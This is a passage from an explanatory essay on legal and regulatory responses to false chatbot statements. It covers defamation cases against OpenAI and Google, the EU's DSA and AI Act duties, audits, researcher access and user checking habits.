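People whom a chatbot defames can instead sue its developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the chatbot invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's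 position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The only known reader noticed the error, so u in the earlier formula was zero, and so was the harm. The result seems right on those facts, but the weight the court gave the warnings is more worrying. A standard warning costs a company almost nothing, and if courts always accepted it, it would reduce the company's losses without reducing anyone else's. Tedone doubts that courts will keep assuming users distrust chatbots as people rely on them more.

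A year later, a regional court in Munich gave much less weight to users' caution. When someone typed a German publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the word for "scam", and the AI Overview described the company as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place, and advised readers what to do. The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

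On 28 May the court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious breach of the law, because they merely help people find what others have written. But the judges held that the AI Overview was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected with them. The first source listed didn't mention the publishers.

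The judges also saw that the usual rule would leave the publishers with nobody to sue. The owners of the cited websites had never made the accusation, so a court couldn't order them to withdraw it. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is responsible for it even if readers can check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

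Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that the judgment was not final and that Google planned to appeal. Google told DW that it invests heavily so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information", but a product used by billions could meet that standard and still give a great many false answers.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search answers as the search engine operator's own statements, reasoning that users understand the answers summarise other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes this view as closer to how AI search works. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly conflict, but a higher court will probably have to choose between their accounts of what an AI summary is.

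American courts have more cases to decide. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. The customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, but the state had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. If the company can prove this, it has two things Walters lacked, readers who believed the falsehood and a measurable financial loss.

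The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements from its AI tools, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The ruling is well short of a finding of liability, because a Delaware complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, and Google had accepted for the sake of argument that an AI's output can be defamatory.

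If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. That test is awkward to apply to a sentence that no employee wrote. Starbuck responds that he had been complaining since December 2023, and that all 22 statements came after his letters reached Google's legal department.

His claim that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him is much weaker, because the figure came from the chatbot. But the case could produce a better figure, because a judge, unlike an outside auditor, can order Google to hand over internal records.

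Google's motion didn't rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content, and considers whether companies now face many expensive lawsuits.

### Why voters and patients rarely sue

All these claimants could identify themselves as the victim of a particular false statement. Most of the harm described in earlier sections is harder to take to court.

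| Harm | Who could sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that a company is a fraud | The company | Showing who read it and believed it, where the law requires that |
| Wrong refund rule from a seller's chatbot | The customer | Proving what the chatbot wrote |
| Old registration deadline | A voter who relied on it | Proving what the chatbot wrote, and putting a price on a vote |
| False history told to a million people | Nobody in particular | No individual has lost anything that a court can measure |

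Suppose an error costs 1,000 people $300 each. Each has a 50% chance of winning in court, so a claim is worth $150 on average, but filing it costs $200 in fees and time, so nobody sues and the company pays none of the $300,000. If the error had instead cost one business $300,000, its claim would be worth $150,000 on average, and the business would very probably sue. Group lawsuits are meant to solve this problem, but they work best when everyone has suffered the same wrong. Chatbots word their answers differently for each user, so each person would have to show that she saw the false version and acted on it.

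Liability could also make companies too cautious. Suppose an AI search tool issues 1,000 warnings that a business is dishonest. Of these, 980 are right and save users $200 each, or $196,000 in total. The other 20 are false and cost innocent businesses $5,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The warnings do more good than harm, but if the company has to pay the $100,000 and earns only a dollar from each correct warning, it will stop answering such questions, and the dishonest businesses will benefit most. A company can easily withdraw a whole category of answers, as Google did when it replaced election summaries with bare lists of links.

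As a possible compromise, the Munich judges suggested requiring a check only after somebody complains. Google would then compare the disputed summary with its source pages, which it can do without contacting anyone. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the summary is. A complaint rule limits the cost of honest mistakes and works well for a company that searches for its own name, but it does little for voters, who usually won't know there is anything to complain about.

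### What European law requires

Regulators can act without an identifiable victim. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. This was a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web (EMARKETER, *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*).

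OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, take reasonable steps to reduce them, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first big national vote after the deadline will be France's presidential election in April 2027.

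Misinformation falls partly within these duties. The DSA's list of systemic risks includes illegal content and harmful effects on elections, public debate, public health and fundamental rights, and a lawful falsehood counts only if it contributes to one of these. If ChatGPT gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date, that would probably qualify, but false advice about travel insurance probably wouldn't. The DSA doesn't prohibit false statements or set a maximum error rate. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that AI tools base voting information on official sources and warn users about possible mistakes, but the guidelines aren't binding.

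The duty covers the whole service, so it could apply to every step from error to harm. OpenAI might improve the answers, change how confidently ChatGPT presents them or send some questions elsewhere. How much the Commission will demand is unknown. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to be settled only through the Commission's supervision over the coming months. Google Search has been in the same tier since 2023, but the law didn't prevent the Munich error or get the publishers a quick correction. One error shows little about the overall error rate, but it suggests that annual risk reports are a slow way to fix individual answers.

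The designation also doesn't settle who is liable for a false answer. The Munich judges had already rejected Google's argument that a company regulated as a search engine should have a search engine's protection in court. Google's search engine is also designated, and OpenAI might make the same argument.

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

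This law barely covers ordinary factual errors. Its introductory text mentions the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk, but the code of practice that most leading developers follow concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation means deliberately distorting what large numbers of people believe or do, which describes the persuasion experiments better than an outdated deadline in Arizona. The act also doesn't give victims a way to claim compensation. The Munich court found that all it added to the publishers' existing rights was the ability to complain to a regulator.

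The worry about who judges the truth applies to these laws too. Companies might remove whatever they expect officials to dislike. That risk is small for registration deadlines but much larger for disputed claims about migration or a war. The DSA helps by also requiring companies to consider freedom of expression, but a cautious company may still say nothing to avoid a dispute with the Commission. Regulators could reduce the risk by starting with questions that have one correct legal answer.

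Compliance also takes a larger share of small developers' revenue. An audit that costs $500,000 takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion, but 10% of one earning $5 million. Both EU laws therefore reserve their strictest duties for very large services or very powerful models. This exempts smaller chatbots, including those that companies build on open models, even though they may well be less accurate.

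### Auditors, researchers and incident reports

An outside audit makes a company's claims about its error rate more believable. It doesn't reduce errors by itself, but the company may work harder to reduce them if it can't alter the reported rate. The DSA's annual audits are compulsory, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, as it does for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Publishing the test method, as the Open Data Institute did with its code and data, would let others catch lenient auditors.

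Independent researchers don't have that conflict of interest, but they have less protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid automated questioning or attempts to bypass safeguards, so researchers who run large tests risk losing their accounts or, less probably, being sued. In 2024 many AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows agreed rules. Such a promise is weaker than a law, since the company decides what good faith means. A law would have to define good faith carefully, because someone planning an attack can also claim to be doing research.

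Even a fully protected researcher can't see what ordinary users ask. The DSA may help, because it lets approved researchers who are studying systemic risks in the EU request private data through a national regulator. Once the DSA's extra duties apply to ChatGPT, researchers could ask how many people asked it about voting, how often it searched before answering and how many users opened the official link. Totals would be enough, so OpenAI wouldn't have to hand over anyone's conversations. The answers would supply N in the earlier formula and improve estimates of u, though only for the EU.

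Incident databases collect cases after the harm. Damien Charlotin's list covers invented court citations, and the AI Incident Database gathers press reports about AI failures of every kind. Neither can show how often errors occur. They could be more useful for alerting developers to errors quickly. A shared channel would have let Arizona's election officials report the outdated ballot deadline to every developer on the same day. Someone would have to verify the reports first, or a campaign could use the channel to get accurate but unwelcome answers removed.

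The AI Act's mandatory incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap. They cover severe outcomes such as deaths and serious damage to health. A case like the bromide poisoning might qualify if investigators could link it to the model, but a missed registration deadline probably wouldn't.

### Better sources, labels and habits

Correcting a public web page can improve the answers of every chatbot that searches the web, including those from companies that ignore regulators. Election offices can delete old deadlines, put exceptions on the same page as the main rule and avoid burying dates in scanned documents. They can also publish their data in a form that software reads easily. These changes cost little compared with retraining a model.

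Full Fact's tests are the best sign that publishing correct information works, because the chatbots made far fewer major errors after the charity published its fact checks. Other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime, so the fact checks may not explain all of the improvement. The remedy also depends on chatbots finding the page, and it fails if the official page is wrong.

Links to election offices are meant to help people catch errors, which lowers u. But hardly anyone in Yazan and colleagues' experiment followed a chatbot's links. A link probably helps more when the user needs it to finish a task. For example, someone who wants to register to vote has to visit the state's site anyway, and will see the real deadline there.

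Labels on AI-made content address forgeries more than mistaken answers. California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible label and offer a free tool for detecting the markers. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start to 2 August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply when a chatbot gives someone a false deadline. The EU's AI Act does cover some published text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

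Even for pictures, a label shows only how the picture was made. A chart labelled as AI-generated can be accurate, and a genuine photograph with a false caption needs no label. People may also start to assume that unlabelled pictures are real, which would help anyone whose software adds no marker. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a different kind of label, showing a chatbot's confidence in its own answer, had little effect on people's judgements.

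User education could reduce both u and a, but the measured results are poor. The lessons that Jaidka and colleagues tested had no benefit a week later, and participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who opened more web pages were no more accurate. Following general advice to check everything also takes a lot of time. If 4% of answers are wrong and a check takes two minutes, a user spends 50 minutes checking for every error she could catch. If developers cut the error rate to 1%, that rises to three hours and 20 minutes.

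Most people will reasonably refuse to check film trivia. They are more likely to adopt a narrower habit of checking a date, a dose or a legal rule on the website of the body that sets it before acting on it. This takes two minutes and can prevent a lost vote, and it would still be worthwhile if error rates were far lower than they are today.
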